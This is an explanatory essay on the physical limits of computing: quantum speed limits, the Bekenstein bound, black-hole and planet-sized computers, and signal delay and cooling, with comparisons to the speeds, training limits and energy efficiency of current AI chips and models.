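In *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021) tested both limits on atoms held in valleys of laser light 433 nanometres apart. A pulse lasting 45 nanoseconds put each atom into a superposition of two internal states. In one state, the atom's valley was shifted sideways and the atom began to slide downhill, while in the other it stayed put and preserved the starting state. A second pulse made the two versions interfere. The researchers measured the overlap between the two versions from the strength of the interference, the average energy from its phase, and the energy spread from the overlap's early fall.

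The team tried 34 combinations of shift and starting state, and every result fell within the limits. In most of them, only the Mandelstam–Tamm limit mattered. In a few with small shifts, the limit from average energy later became stricter. The atoms in those runs never came close to a state fully distinguishable from the starting one, so they tested the limit's extended form, which covers partial changes. Both limits follow from the basic equation of quantum mechanics, so a violation would have been a far bigger problem for physics than for computing.

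### How much a region can hold

The main limit on memory came from a puzzle about black holes. In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein asked what happens to the second law of thermodynamics when a box of hot gas falls into a black hole. The gas takes its entropy with it, so the entropy outside decreases. In *Black Holes and Entropy*, he answered that the black hole also has entropy, proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface beyond which nothing can escape. This entropy measures the information about the interior that nobody outside can reach.

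Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, explains how this leads to a limit on ordinary objects. Someone trying to cheat the second law would want to drop in a lot of entropy with very little energy, because the energy is what enlarges the hole. The best method is to lower the box slowly on a string, extracting work from its weight, and to let go at the last moment. But a box of radius R can't bring its centre closer to the horizon than R without part of it going in. The energy it adds at that point is proportional to ER divided by the hole's mass. The entropy that the hole gains per unit of energy is proportional to its mass, so the mass cancels out, and so does the strength of gravity. The hole gains 2πER/ħc units of k, and the second law holds only if the box contained no more than that:

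S/k ≤ 2πER/ħc

This is the Bekenstein bound. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, and substituting E = mc² gives a maximum of 2.6 × 10^43 bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres.

The behavior of light explains why memory grows with both size and energy, without any need for black holes. A light wave confined to a region of size R can't be much longer than R, so the lowest-energy packet of light that fits has an energy of about ħc/R, which is lower in a larger region. An energy E is enough for about ER/ħc of these packets, and the number of ways to arrange them determines how much the region can store.

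Another limit depends only on surface area. It is about 10^69 bits per square metre, which a black hole reaches. For anything of laboratory size, this limit is weaker by more than 23 orders of magnitude, according to *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics*.

### What the Bekenstein bound limits

Physicists argued about the bound through the 1980s and 1990s, often because they meant different things by S, E and R. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) concludes that whether the bound holds depends on how those quantities are defined and which systems are included.

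Don Page proposed a counterexample that divides a sphere of radius R into n thin shells with perfectly conducting walls and puts a single photon into one of them. Each shell offers three suitable wave patterns, so not knowing which pattern the photon is in gives an entropy of ln(3n). The photon's average energy stays near 2ħc/R however many shells there are, so with about 100,000 shells the entropy would exceed the bound. Bekenstein replied in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that this leaves out the walls, which need electric charges to reflect light. The mass of those charges raises the bound, 2πER/ħc, above 2n⁴. The reply works, but Bousso points out that if E must include the mass of every container, hardly any system comes near the bound.

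Casini (2008) proved a version of the bound in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*. Quantum fluctuations give even empty space some entropy, so Casini subtracts the entropy and energy that a region would have if it were empty. The resulting theorem concerns how well measurements inside the region can distinguish its contents from empty space. It follows from quantum mechanics and special relativity, as *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) also concludes, and Casini argues that it adds no new physical constraint to them. The bound is more secure as a result, because it no longer depends on a thought experiment with a string and a black hole.

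Measuring entropy relative to empty space also makes it less obvious that the bound limits memory, because the result can be negative, which makes no sense for a number of stored bits. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the usual reading of the bound as a limit on information "folklore rather than established fact". They tested that reading with a model in which a stationary sender signals to an accelerating receiver by choosing which of many kinds of particle to create. The acceleration makes empty space look warm to the receiver, which adds noise.

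In this model, the bound limited how many ordinary bits and quantum bits reached the receiver, but not how many "zero-bits" did. Zero-bits are a weaker resource that is enough, for example, to check whether a quantum state matches a given one. Their number grew without limit as the sender used more kinds of particle. When Hayden and Wang restricted the sender's space and energy as well as the receiver's, the bound limited zero-bits too. A self-contained computer writes and reads its memory within the same limited space and energy, so zero-bits don't seem to let computer memory exceed the bound.

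### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" combines the limits on speed and memory. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, about the energy of a 21-megaton bomb, so the speed limit of 4E/h allows it at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

The Bekenstein bound would allow a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, 1.6 × 10^42 bits of memory. Lloyd's estimate is much lower because he counts only the states that known kinds of matter and radiation could take up. He assumes that all the mass has turned into light, which spreads over every available wave pattern. In a litre, that much light has a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvins. Its entropy is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Adding other kinds of particle would raise this only slightly, since 10,000 times as many kinds would give only ten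 times the memory.

The machine would therefore be a ball of plasma at over half a billion degrees, with an outward pressure of about 300 trillion atmospheres. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang". It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat, and Lloyd calculates that it would overheat if it made more than about one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

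Counting all of mc² is also difficult to justify because the theorem measures energy from the lowest level the system can reach, and a kilogram of ordinary matter can't simply turn into light. Every process yet observed conserves the total number of protons and neutrons (with antiparticles counted as negative). Lloyd sets this constraint aside because the formation and evaporation of a black hole would not conserve that number. If nuclear fusion were the only process available, at most about 1% of the mass could be released as energy, and the maximum speed would be about a hundred times lower.

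Lloyd's estimate for ordinary solid matter is more useful to an engineer. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atoms. If each atom stored one bit and computed using the normal electrical forces between atoms, each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. Existing quantum computers store single bits on single atoms, but controlling 10^25 atoms and getting the data out would be much harder. At 10^12 bits per second, reading even 10^23 bits one after another would take thousands of years.

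### Black-hole computers

Squeezing the laptop lowers its memory capacity, because the Bekenstein bound shrinks with the radius. The smallest it can get is a black hole, which for one kilogram has a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. It would hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, exactly what the bound allows. This is about five petabytes, which a data centre can already store. The black hole's maximum speed would still be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

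Whether such an object could compute depends on what happens to the information that falls in. If it comes out again, scrambled, in the hole's radiation, someone could in principle encode a problem in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from the radiation. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, give reasons to think this is hopeless in practice. A hole's lifetime grows as the cube of its mass, and one with the mass of the Sun would last 10^67 years. By their formula, a hole that evaporates within a century can have a mass of at most about 330,000 tonnes, and would be far smaller than a proton.

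Errors are the worse problem. The number of operations a black hole performs over its lifetime grows as the fourth power of its mass, but its memory grows only as the square. Entropy from errors would therefore overflow the memory unless the error rate were below roughly (Planck mass/M)², where M is the hole's mass and the Planck mass is 2.2 × 10^-8 kilograms. A one-kilogram hole would have to make fewer than one error in about 10^15 operations, and the 330,000-tonne hole fewer than one in 10^32. Decoding the radiation may also be as hard as breaking a strong cipher.

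### The universe and living things

In 2002 Lloyd applied the speed limit to the whole universe. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, restate the result that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^120 bits since the Big Bang. As a rough check, 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter running at the laptop's rate for 13.8 billion years would perform about 2 × 10^121 operations, so the figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude or so. Any change in any particle counts as an operation, so this is a generous limit on brute-force search. Trying every setting of 400 on-off switches would take 2^400, or 2.6 × 10^120, attempts, which is roughly the limit.

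Lloyd and Reilly wrote their paper to correct physicist Philip Kurian's estimate for all life on Earth, published earlier in 2025. They count a "bio-op" each time a living thing makes or breaks a chemical bond for some purpose. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, and making or breaking a bond takes from 0.1 to a few electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). This gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second, and 10^50 to 10^52 over four billion years.

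That is about ten orders of magnitude above Kurian's lower figure and eight to ten below his upper one. Lloyd and Reilly say that Kurian got the upper figure by assuming that all the mass of living things computes. That can't be the whole explanation, because at the laptop's rate one kilogram would pass 10^60 operations in about sixty years.

Their own totals depend mainly on how they define a bio-op. They divide the energy that life uses by the energy of a bond, so the quantum speed limit does not enter the calculation. They also estimate that one human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, about as many operations as all the world's computers. That comparison no longer holds, because a single gigawatt of current AI chips performs at least a hundred times as many. The two kinds of operation were also never equivalent, since most of the body's bond-making is digestion, growth and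 repair.

### Does every operation need a new state?

Lloyd's speed limits assume that each elementary step of a computation changes one state into a fully distinguishable one. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) states this explicitly. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) constructs a mathematical model of a computer that violates this assumption, although it seems hard to doubt because a flipped bit is in a distinguishable state.

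The model has a row of clock bits alongside its data bits. Exactly one clock bit is 1, and each time that 1 moves one place along the row, the machine applies the next gate in its program. The 1 behaves like a quantum particle on a line, so it can be in many places at once. Jordan spreads it into a wave about as long as the whole program. After moving one place, a wave this wide still overlaps almost completely with its previous position, so the machine can apply a gate while its overall state hardly changes. By the time the wave has crossed the whole program, the machine has passed through only about three distinguishable states, regardless of how many gates the program has.

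Extra idle steps at both ends of the row ensure that no gate has acted at the start and that nearly all of the wave has passed the last gate by the end. In Jordan's worked example, the machine gives the finished result at least 88% of the time. The gates act in order even though the time at which each one acts is very uncertain. The uncertainties are correlated, because the 1 can reach a later gate only by passing the earlier ones.

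As the number of gates G in a program grows, the machine's energy falls as 1/G² but its speed falls only as 1/G, so the number of gates per second for each joule grows without limit. But raising the machine's speed without limit at a fixed energy would require ever stronger forces between its parts, and Jordan leaves open whether capping those forces would bring back a speed limit. Nobody knows whether such a machine could work reliably despite noise, either.

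Jordan's model is consistent with the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits changes of state. In the model, a computation can perform more operations than it has changes of state. Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 per second is therefore a physical limit on how often a kilogram can change state, but whether it also limits operations depends on the computer's design. The same is true of the figure for the universe.

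Jordan doubts that physics allows unlimited speed, and suggests that the speed of light and the density of bits would limit it instead. This limit is easy to estimate for ordinary matter. Neighbouring atoms are about 0.2 nanometres apart, and light takes 7 × 10^-19 seconds to cross that distance. If a gate needs a signal to pass between two neighbours, each atom can take part in at most about 1.5 × 10^18 gates per second, and a kilogram of atoms can perform at most about 10^43 gates per second. This limit is a thousand times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, and it doesn't depend on the machine's energy.

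### Compared with an AI chip

An AI chip that draws one kilowatt and does 10^13 FLOP per joule performs 10^16 FLOP, or about 10^19 logical operations, per second. Suppose it weighs about a kilogram with its circuit board and has 250 gigabytes (2 × 10^12 bits) of memory.

| One kilogram of | Operations per second | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 10^19 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 10^40 | 10^25 |
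| Lloyd's laptop | 5 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Black hole | 5 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^16 |

The chip is more than 31 orders of magnitude slower than Lloyd's laptop and has 19 orders of magnitude less memory. Ordinary matter is a fairer comparison, but the chip still falls short by 21 orders of magnitude in speed and nearly 13 in memory. Jordan's objection makes no practical difference to a chip, since it could only raise a limit that is already out of reach. The Bekenstein bound is looser still, at 30 orders of magnitude above the chip's memory. In *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, Bekenstein (2014) accepted that it is too weak to be of practical use in planning a computer memory.

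A stricter test counts only the energy a chip uses to switch, excluding the energy in its mass. Reilly and Lloyd estimate this switching energy at about 10^-16 joules per operation for a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, that energy could change a state in 1.7 × 10^-18 seconds. A 5-gigahertz processor takes 2 × 10^-10 seconds per clock cycle, about a hundred million times longer.

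## Signal delay, cooling and the size of a fast machine

Individual switches could in principle become far faster than today's, but a machine made of many switches must also carry signals between them and remove their heat. Signals take longer to cross a larger machine, but a more compact one is harder to cool.

### Chains of dependent steps

Extra hardware can do more work at once, but it doesn't help with a step that needs the result of the step before. A weather simulation, for example, can't calculate conditions at noon until it has calculated those at eleven. A machine's serial speed is how fast it gets through a chain of steps like these.

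Many jobs are partly a chain and partly work that processors can share. Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from sharing. If a fraction s of the work has to run in order and N processors divide the rest, the job speeds up by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are spent on steps that must run one after another. Ten processors finish it in 14.5 hours, a hundred in just under 6, and a thousand in about 5.1. The job can never take less than 5 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 20. If all the steps must run one after another, extra processors don't make the job faster.

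The law assumes that the method stays the same, and this assumption is weak. Adding a million numbers one after another takes 999,999 steps, but processors that add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, need only 20 rounds. People also tend to use bigger machines for bigger jobs, in which the chain of steps that must run in order is often a smaller share of the work. Some chains, though, seem to have no shortcut like adding in pairs, and can be sped up only by making each step faster.

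### How long light takes

A step can't finish before its inputs arrive, and no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second. The last column of this table shows each delay multiplied by a million, which is how long it would seem to a mind running a million times faster than a human one.

| Distance | Light delay | Ticks of a 5-gigahertz clock | Felt by a million-fold mind |
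|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.5 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Data centre, 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 17,000 | 3.3 seconds |
| Earth, 12,700 km | 42 milliseconds | 210 million | 12 hours |
| Jupiter, 140,000 km | 0.47 seconds | 2.3 billion | 5.4 days |

For such a mind, a conversation with the far end of a data centre would have noticeable pauses, and an answer to a question sent to the other side of the Earth would take a day to arrive. Real delays are longer because light in glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its full speed and cables go around the Earth, not through it. A one-way message would take about 100 milliseconds, or 28 hours of the mind's time.

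A delay matters only in relation to how fast the parts work. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the two with a ratio:

S = length/(signal speed × time per step)

S is the time a signal takes to cross a machine divided by the time the machine takes to complete one cycle. When S is far above 1, data from one end of the machine takes many cycles to reach the other. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at up to about 100 metres per second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so its S is about 1. Sandberg put the microprocessors of 1999 at between 0.001 and 0.01. A 3-centimetre chip running at 5 gigahertz would have an S of 0.5 even if its signals travelled at the speed of light.

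The same reasoning limits the size of a mind that works as a whole. Human minds work as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. Sandberg concludes that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across before delays began to slow it down. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 30 metres. Both figures assume that signals cross the mind only once per thought, and a mind that needed ten crossings would have to be a tenth of the size.

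### Heat leaves through the surface

Packing a fast machine tightly shortens these delays but makes it hard to cool. Its parts produce heat throughout its volume, and that heat can leave only through its surface. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four.

For a ball that cools only by radiating heat into cold space, Sandberg works out the largest possible radius as

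r = 3σT⁴/P

where P is the heat produced per cubic metre, T is the highest temperature the machine can stand, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 in standard units. A rack of AI chips produces very roughly 100 kilowatts per cubic metre. A solid ball of such machinery would reach 600 kelvins, hot enough to ruin it, at a radius of only 22 centimetres. Data centres avoid this by pumping air and water past the chips and by spreading the racks over a wide floor, which makes the cables between them longer.

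Better cooling lets more heat cross each square metre, but only up to a limit. Fins and folds don't help a large machine much either. Earley (2020) points out in *Engines of Parsimony* that their heat still has to pass through the smallest surface without hollows that encloses the whole machine.

The growth of computing speed with size follows from this. Let φ be the most heat that can cross a square metre each second. A ball of radius R can then get rid of at most 4πR²φ watts. If every operation releases at least a fixed amount of heat ε, as it does in an irreversible machine, then

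operations per second ≤ 4πR²φ/ε

The total therefore grows as R², while the number of parts grows as R³. Either most of the parts stay idle or each one runs at a speed proportional to 1/R. Earley notes that the idle interior could serve as memory.

A reversible machine does better because it loses less energy per operation when it runs slowly. If each part performs f operations per second and each operation releases heat af, where a is a constant, then the part produces af² watts. With n parts per cubic metre in a volume V and a surface area A, the machine can run as fast as its surface allows when

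af² × nV = φA

Solving for f and multiplying by the number of parts, nV, gives the total rate:

operations per second = √(nφ/a) × √(AV)

For a ball of radius R, √(AV) grows as R^2.5. If the radius increases a hundredfold, the machine has a million times as many parts. An irreversible machine can then do 10,000 times as many operations per second, and a reversible one 100,000 times as many. Each part therefore runs 100 times slower in the irreversible machine and 10 times slower in the reversible one. Making a machine bigger increases its total output but lowers its serial speed, even before accounting for signal delays.

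Earley credits this scaling law to earlier work by Michael Frank, and argues that no architecture can beat it, including a quantum computer. A quantum computer can in principle run without friction, but its surroundings disturb it, and correcting the resulting errors releases heat. Correcting them more often reduces this heat, because the chance of an error grows at first with the square of the time since the last correction. But by the Margolus–Levitin theorem, the energy available in the machine limits how often it can make corrections. That energy grows with the machine's volume, and the heat it can shed grows with its surface area, so the limit again scales as √(AV).

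The law is an upper limit, and real reversible machines may fall short of it. In 2002, Frank considered it an open question whether reversible logic could work at very low energies in large three-dimensional machines. One difficulty was keeping the parts synchronized. Norman Margolus had described a reversible machine that needs no central clock, but his proof that it runs steadily covered only the case where its parts work in parallel along a single dimension. A central clock would have to recycle its own energy almost perfectly, and nobody had shown in detail how to build one. Earley later suggested molecular computers as a way to reach the limit, but this proposal is still far from a working design.

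### A computer the size of a planet

Sandberg sketched a planet-sized computer called Zeus to see how these constraints combine. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. It could not be much bigger at that density, because gravity would crush solid diamond at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres.

Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in a picosecond, which is also the time they take to switch. Each node has about a hundred links, mostly to its neighbours, with about one in a hundred going to a distant part of the planet. Those few long links take up 2,200 times as much space as the nodes themselves. The number of nodes grows as the cube of the radius and the length of the long links grows with the radius, so the space for links grows as its fourth power. Sandberg therefore puts all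 the nodes in a shell 1,350 metres thick at the surface, where they are also easiest to cool, and fills the interior with links. By these dimensions, Zeus has room for about 5 × 10^28 nodes. (Sandberg's figure of 5 × 10^37 must be a mistake, since that many would not fit inside the ball.)

At 4 kelvins, Zeus can radiate only 10^10 watts, about as much as ten of today's largest data centres use. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second, or about 5,000 per node. Each node switches a trillion times per second, so almost all of its computing would have to be reversible. Sandberg's energy budget covers errors and communication but leaves out the energy loss that increases with switching speed. If each node lost even a millionth of kT per switch, Zeus would produce a few hundred times more heat than it could radiate, so the picosecond switching looks too optimistic.

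Light takes 60 milliseconds to cross Zeus, long enough for one of its components to switch 60 billion times. Zeus could therefore think as a single mind at about human speed, but not much faster. Its parts could think far faster if they used only nearby information.

Spreading the machine out solves the cooling problem but makes the delays worse. Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm of computers and solar collectors around a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus, but a message between distant parts would take 11 minutes on average. Making the parts faster has a similar effect. A third design, made of matter as dense as an atomic nucleus, is only a hundred kilometres in size, but its parts switch so quickly that S is even higher than for Uranos.

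Sandberg suggests a large mind could cope with these delays by working in layers. Fast local parts would handle most of the detail, and slower, wider levels would guide them. Human brains do something like this. Low-level systems start many actions several hundred milliseconds before people become aware of them, yet people feel they started those actions consciously. A planet-sized mind might likewise seem unified to itself.

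This is a reasonable conjecture about how such a mind could stay coordinated, but layers don't remove the delays imposed by the speed of light. A line of thought that repeatedly needs facts from all over the machine would still have to wait for them. A very large and fast machine would probably be more like a scientific community than one person, with much of its thinking done in parallel and slow agreement on anything that involved the whole machine.

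### How delay limits training

AI developers already face a version of this problem. To train a language model, they run it on a batch of text, calculate how each of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change, make the changes and start on the next batch. Thousands of chips can share the work on one batch, but the model's layers have to run in order, and each update has to wait for the one before.

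Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out the largest training run that could finish in three months. They assumed a model with 100 blocks of layers, in which each update takes at least 400 matrix multiplications one after another. They measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for even a small multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip. Allowing a similar time for the chips to exchange results gives 9 microseconds per multiplication, however many chips there are. The limit follows in a few steps:

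1. Each update takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, so three months is long enough for 2.2 billion updates.
2. At four million tokens (words or pieces of words) per update, the model can train on 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
3. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
4. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

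Erdil and Schneider-Joseph caution that their estimate of the limit set by signal delay could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. In smaller training runs, starting at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP on the H100 chips of the time, chips begin to sit idle while they wait for data. They expected training runs to reach that size in about three years, or around 2027. Faster links between chips can postpone this idling, but they don't remove the delay that sets the higher limit.

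Neither limit is physical. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, so most of the delay within a cluster comes from the chips and network equipment. Cutting this delay tenfold would raise the higher limit a hundredfold, since the run could then use ten times as many tokens on a model ten times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could go further, because the delay would then be only several times as long as a chip takes to fetch data from its own memory.

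Better algorithms could matter more. Processing more text per update reduces the number of updates, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text adds little. If that size grows as the sixth root of the total computation used in training, the chips start to sit idle at 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If it grows as the cube root, as data from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggested, they don't sit idle until about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. These estimates differ by five orders of magnitude, so they are more useful for showing what the limit depends on than for predicting when AI training will reach it.

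Power and money may well run out first. A run of 2 × 10^31 FLOP in three months needs 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP per second. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, that takes 250 gigawatts, even if no chip is idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of just 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### How fast a model can write

A trained model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so its writing speed is a good measure of serial speed. In 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second from Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX system. Larger models are slower. *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) reports 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. The startup Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B, a small model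 from 2024, at 17,000 tokens per second (Willison, 2026).

The Groq system splits each multiplication among many of its 256 chips, which then combine their results. Every transfer between chips has a fixed start-up delay. When the system is generating a single answer, the pieces of data are so small that this delay can cancel the gain from splitting the work. NVIDIA reduces the delay by planning every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the program starts. Some systems also avoid running the large model separately for each token. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those that match its own predictions.

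People are much slower. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A skilled typist writes two words, or about ten characters, a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Finger speed doesn't seem to be the limit, because memorising is also slow. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes took in 5 bits per second. Reading and recognising objects reach 30 to 50 bits per second. But the senses take in about a billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained the gap.

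A token is about four characters of English, so by the same measure it carries about 4 bits.

| Model | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Taalas) | 17,000 | 68,000 | 6,800 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Groq 3 LPX) | 3,431 | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Cerebras) | 981 | 3,900 | 390 |

These multiples compare writing speeds, but the difference in thinking speed may be smaller. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the human figure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, so hitting a key harder doesn't count if the text stays the same. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a short answer, and by that standard many of those tokens shouldn't count either. Popular coding tools also run at only about 60 tokens per second, according to NVIDIA, or 24 times the human rate.

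Even the fastest of these systems is far from a million times human speed, which would require about 2.5 million tokens per second, or one every 0.4 microseconds. If the model has 100 layers and its chips have to exchange results once per layer, each exchange must finish within 4 nanoseconds. Light travels 1.2 metres in that time, so the machine would have to be about that size or smaller, and its chips would need to respond almost instantly.

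Cooling wouldn't necessarily rule this out. A model the size of Gemma 4 needs about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so at 10^13 FLOP per joule the machine would use about 16 kilowatts, plus the power needed to move data. Liquid cooling can remove that much heat from a cubic metre. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would need about 500 kilowatts in the same space, which would be much harder to cool.

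## How far today's chips are from their limits

NVIDIA rates Rubin, its leading AI chip of 2026, at 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second with four-bit numbers. The chip can draw 2,300 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. At that power and speed, it does about 1.5 × 10^13 four-bit FLOP per joule, so each operation uses about 16 million kT.

Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and move, but they are less precise. A four-bit number can take only 16 different values, which is too coarse for a weather simulation but good enough for much of the arithmetic in a neural network. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin does only 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. NVIDIA also advertises a four-bit speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, but that figure counts multiplications that the chip skips after setting some of the values to zero.

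On paper, a whole data centre comes close to the same efficiency. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips doing 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit FLOP per second, or 1.4 × 10^13 per joule. The chips alone would need 92 megawatts at full power, which leaves little for cooling and networking, so the efficiency figure is probably optimistic. A chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), shows cooling taking 30 to 35% of a data centre's power, although the bank expects sites designed for Rubin to use more than 90% of their power for computing.

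### Gains from shorter numbers

This table compares Rubin with two earlier NVIDIA chips, using MUFG's power ratings. The figures are in trillions of FLOP per joule.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| B300 (2025) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |

(The 8-bit figure for the H100 and the 16-bit figure for the B300 assume that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, as it usually does.)

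In four years, energy efficiency rose by less than a quarter at 16 bits, by a factor of 2.7 at 8 bits, and by a factor of more than five when each chip uses the shortest numbers its circuits support. The 40% annual growth reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) would have raised efficiency by a factor of 3.8 over the same period.

The long-run trend also includes gains from shorter numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit efficiency of the best GPUs (graphics processors, which do most AI computing) grew 55% a year from 2007 to 2025. GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the older chips. Those circuits and the tensor cores introduced a year later, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once,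 together raised speeds about tenfold. Without that jump, efficiency would have grown roughly 37% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that chips can keep improving by using fewer bits per number. A number needs at least one bit, so four bits can be halved only twice, and the values become very coarse before they reach one bit.

### The cost of moving data

Most of a chip's energy goes into moving numbers around, because the arithmetic takes very little. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* reproduces a table, compiled by the engineer Mark Horowitz, of energy use in a typical general-purpose processor. A picojoule is 10^-12 joules, and a cache is a small memory on the chip.

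| Operation | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
| Read from the nearest cache | 10 |
| Read from the farthest cache | 100 |
| Read from memory outside the chip | 1,300–2,600 |

One trip to outside memory therefore takes as much energy as at least 13,000 additions.

Sending data along wires takes a lot of energy because the chip has to charge them. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the capacitance of wires on a chip as about 2 picofarads per centimetre, or 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. Changing the voltage of a one-millimetre wire by 0.7 volts dissipates ½CV², or 0.05 picojoules. Sending a 32-bit number one millimetre can therefore take 1.6 picojoules, as much energy as 16 additions.

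Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but charging a millimetre of wire takes about as much energy as before. Ho and colleagues found that wire capacitance per centimetre stayed the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. In 2004, wires already accounted for about half of chips' switching energy, and their share has probably grown since.

AI chips save energy by using each number many times after fetching it. Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory, or 3.8 × 10^13 four-bit numbers. At that rate, it has to do about 900 operations with each number to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. This is possible in training, when the chip works on a lot of text at once. But a model writing an answer for one person uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition per token. Companies therefore have each chip answer many people at once, and even then much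 of the arithmetic hardware is often idle.

Ho and colleagues estimate that reading from memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit. At that rate, Rubin's memory would use about 770 watts at full speed, a third of the chip's power. Newer memory may use less energy per bit, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt grew only 19% a year, while 16-bit arithmetic per watt grew 55%.

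### A limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum number of four-bit operations per joule that a conventional chip could ever do. They estimated the energy used to switch transistors and the energy used to charge wires, then added the two.

A transistor could in principle switch using little more energy than the Landauer limit, but it would then make constant errors. Ho and colleagues allowed between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, which is about 10 to 350 times the limit. They took 30 switches as the minimum per operation, because a circuit that multiplies two four-bit whole numbers needs about 300 transistors, and only a tenth of the transistors in a typical chip switch at each tick of the clock. They took 3,000 switches as the maximum, because real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic, and the H100 has around ten times as many transistors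 for each 16-bit operation as the multiplication itself needs. Together, these ranges imply between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule.

For the wires, they used

energy per operation = capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage²

They assumed that each switch charges one wire, and that engineers might reduce the capacitance by up to ten times. The length depends on how small transistors can get, and they allowed 12.5 to 190 nanometres, compared with about 240 today. The voltage could be 0.1 to 0.6 volts. These figures give between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule. (The paper gives 1.3 × 10^18 as the upper end, apparently a slip, since its own discussion of leakage uses 10^19.)

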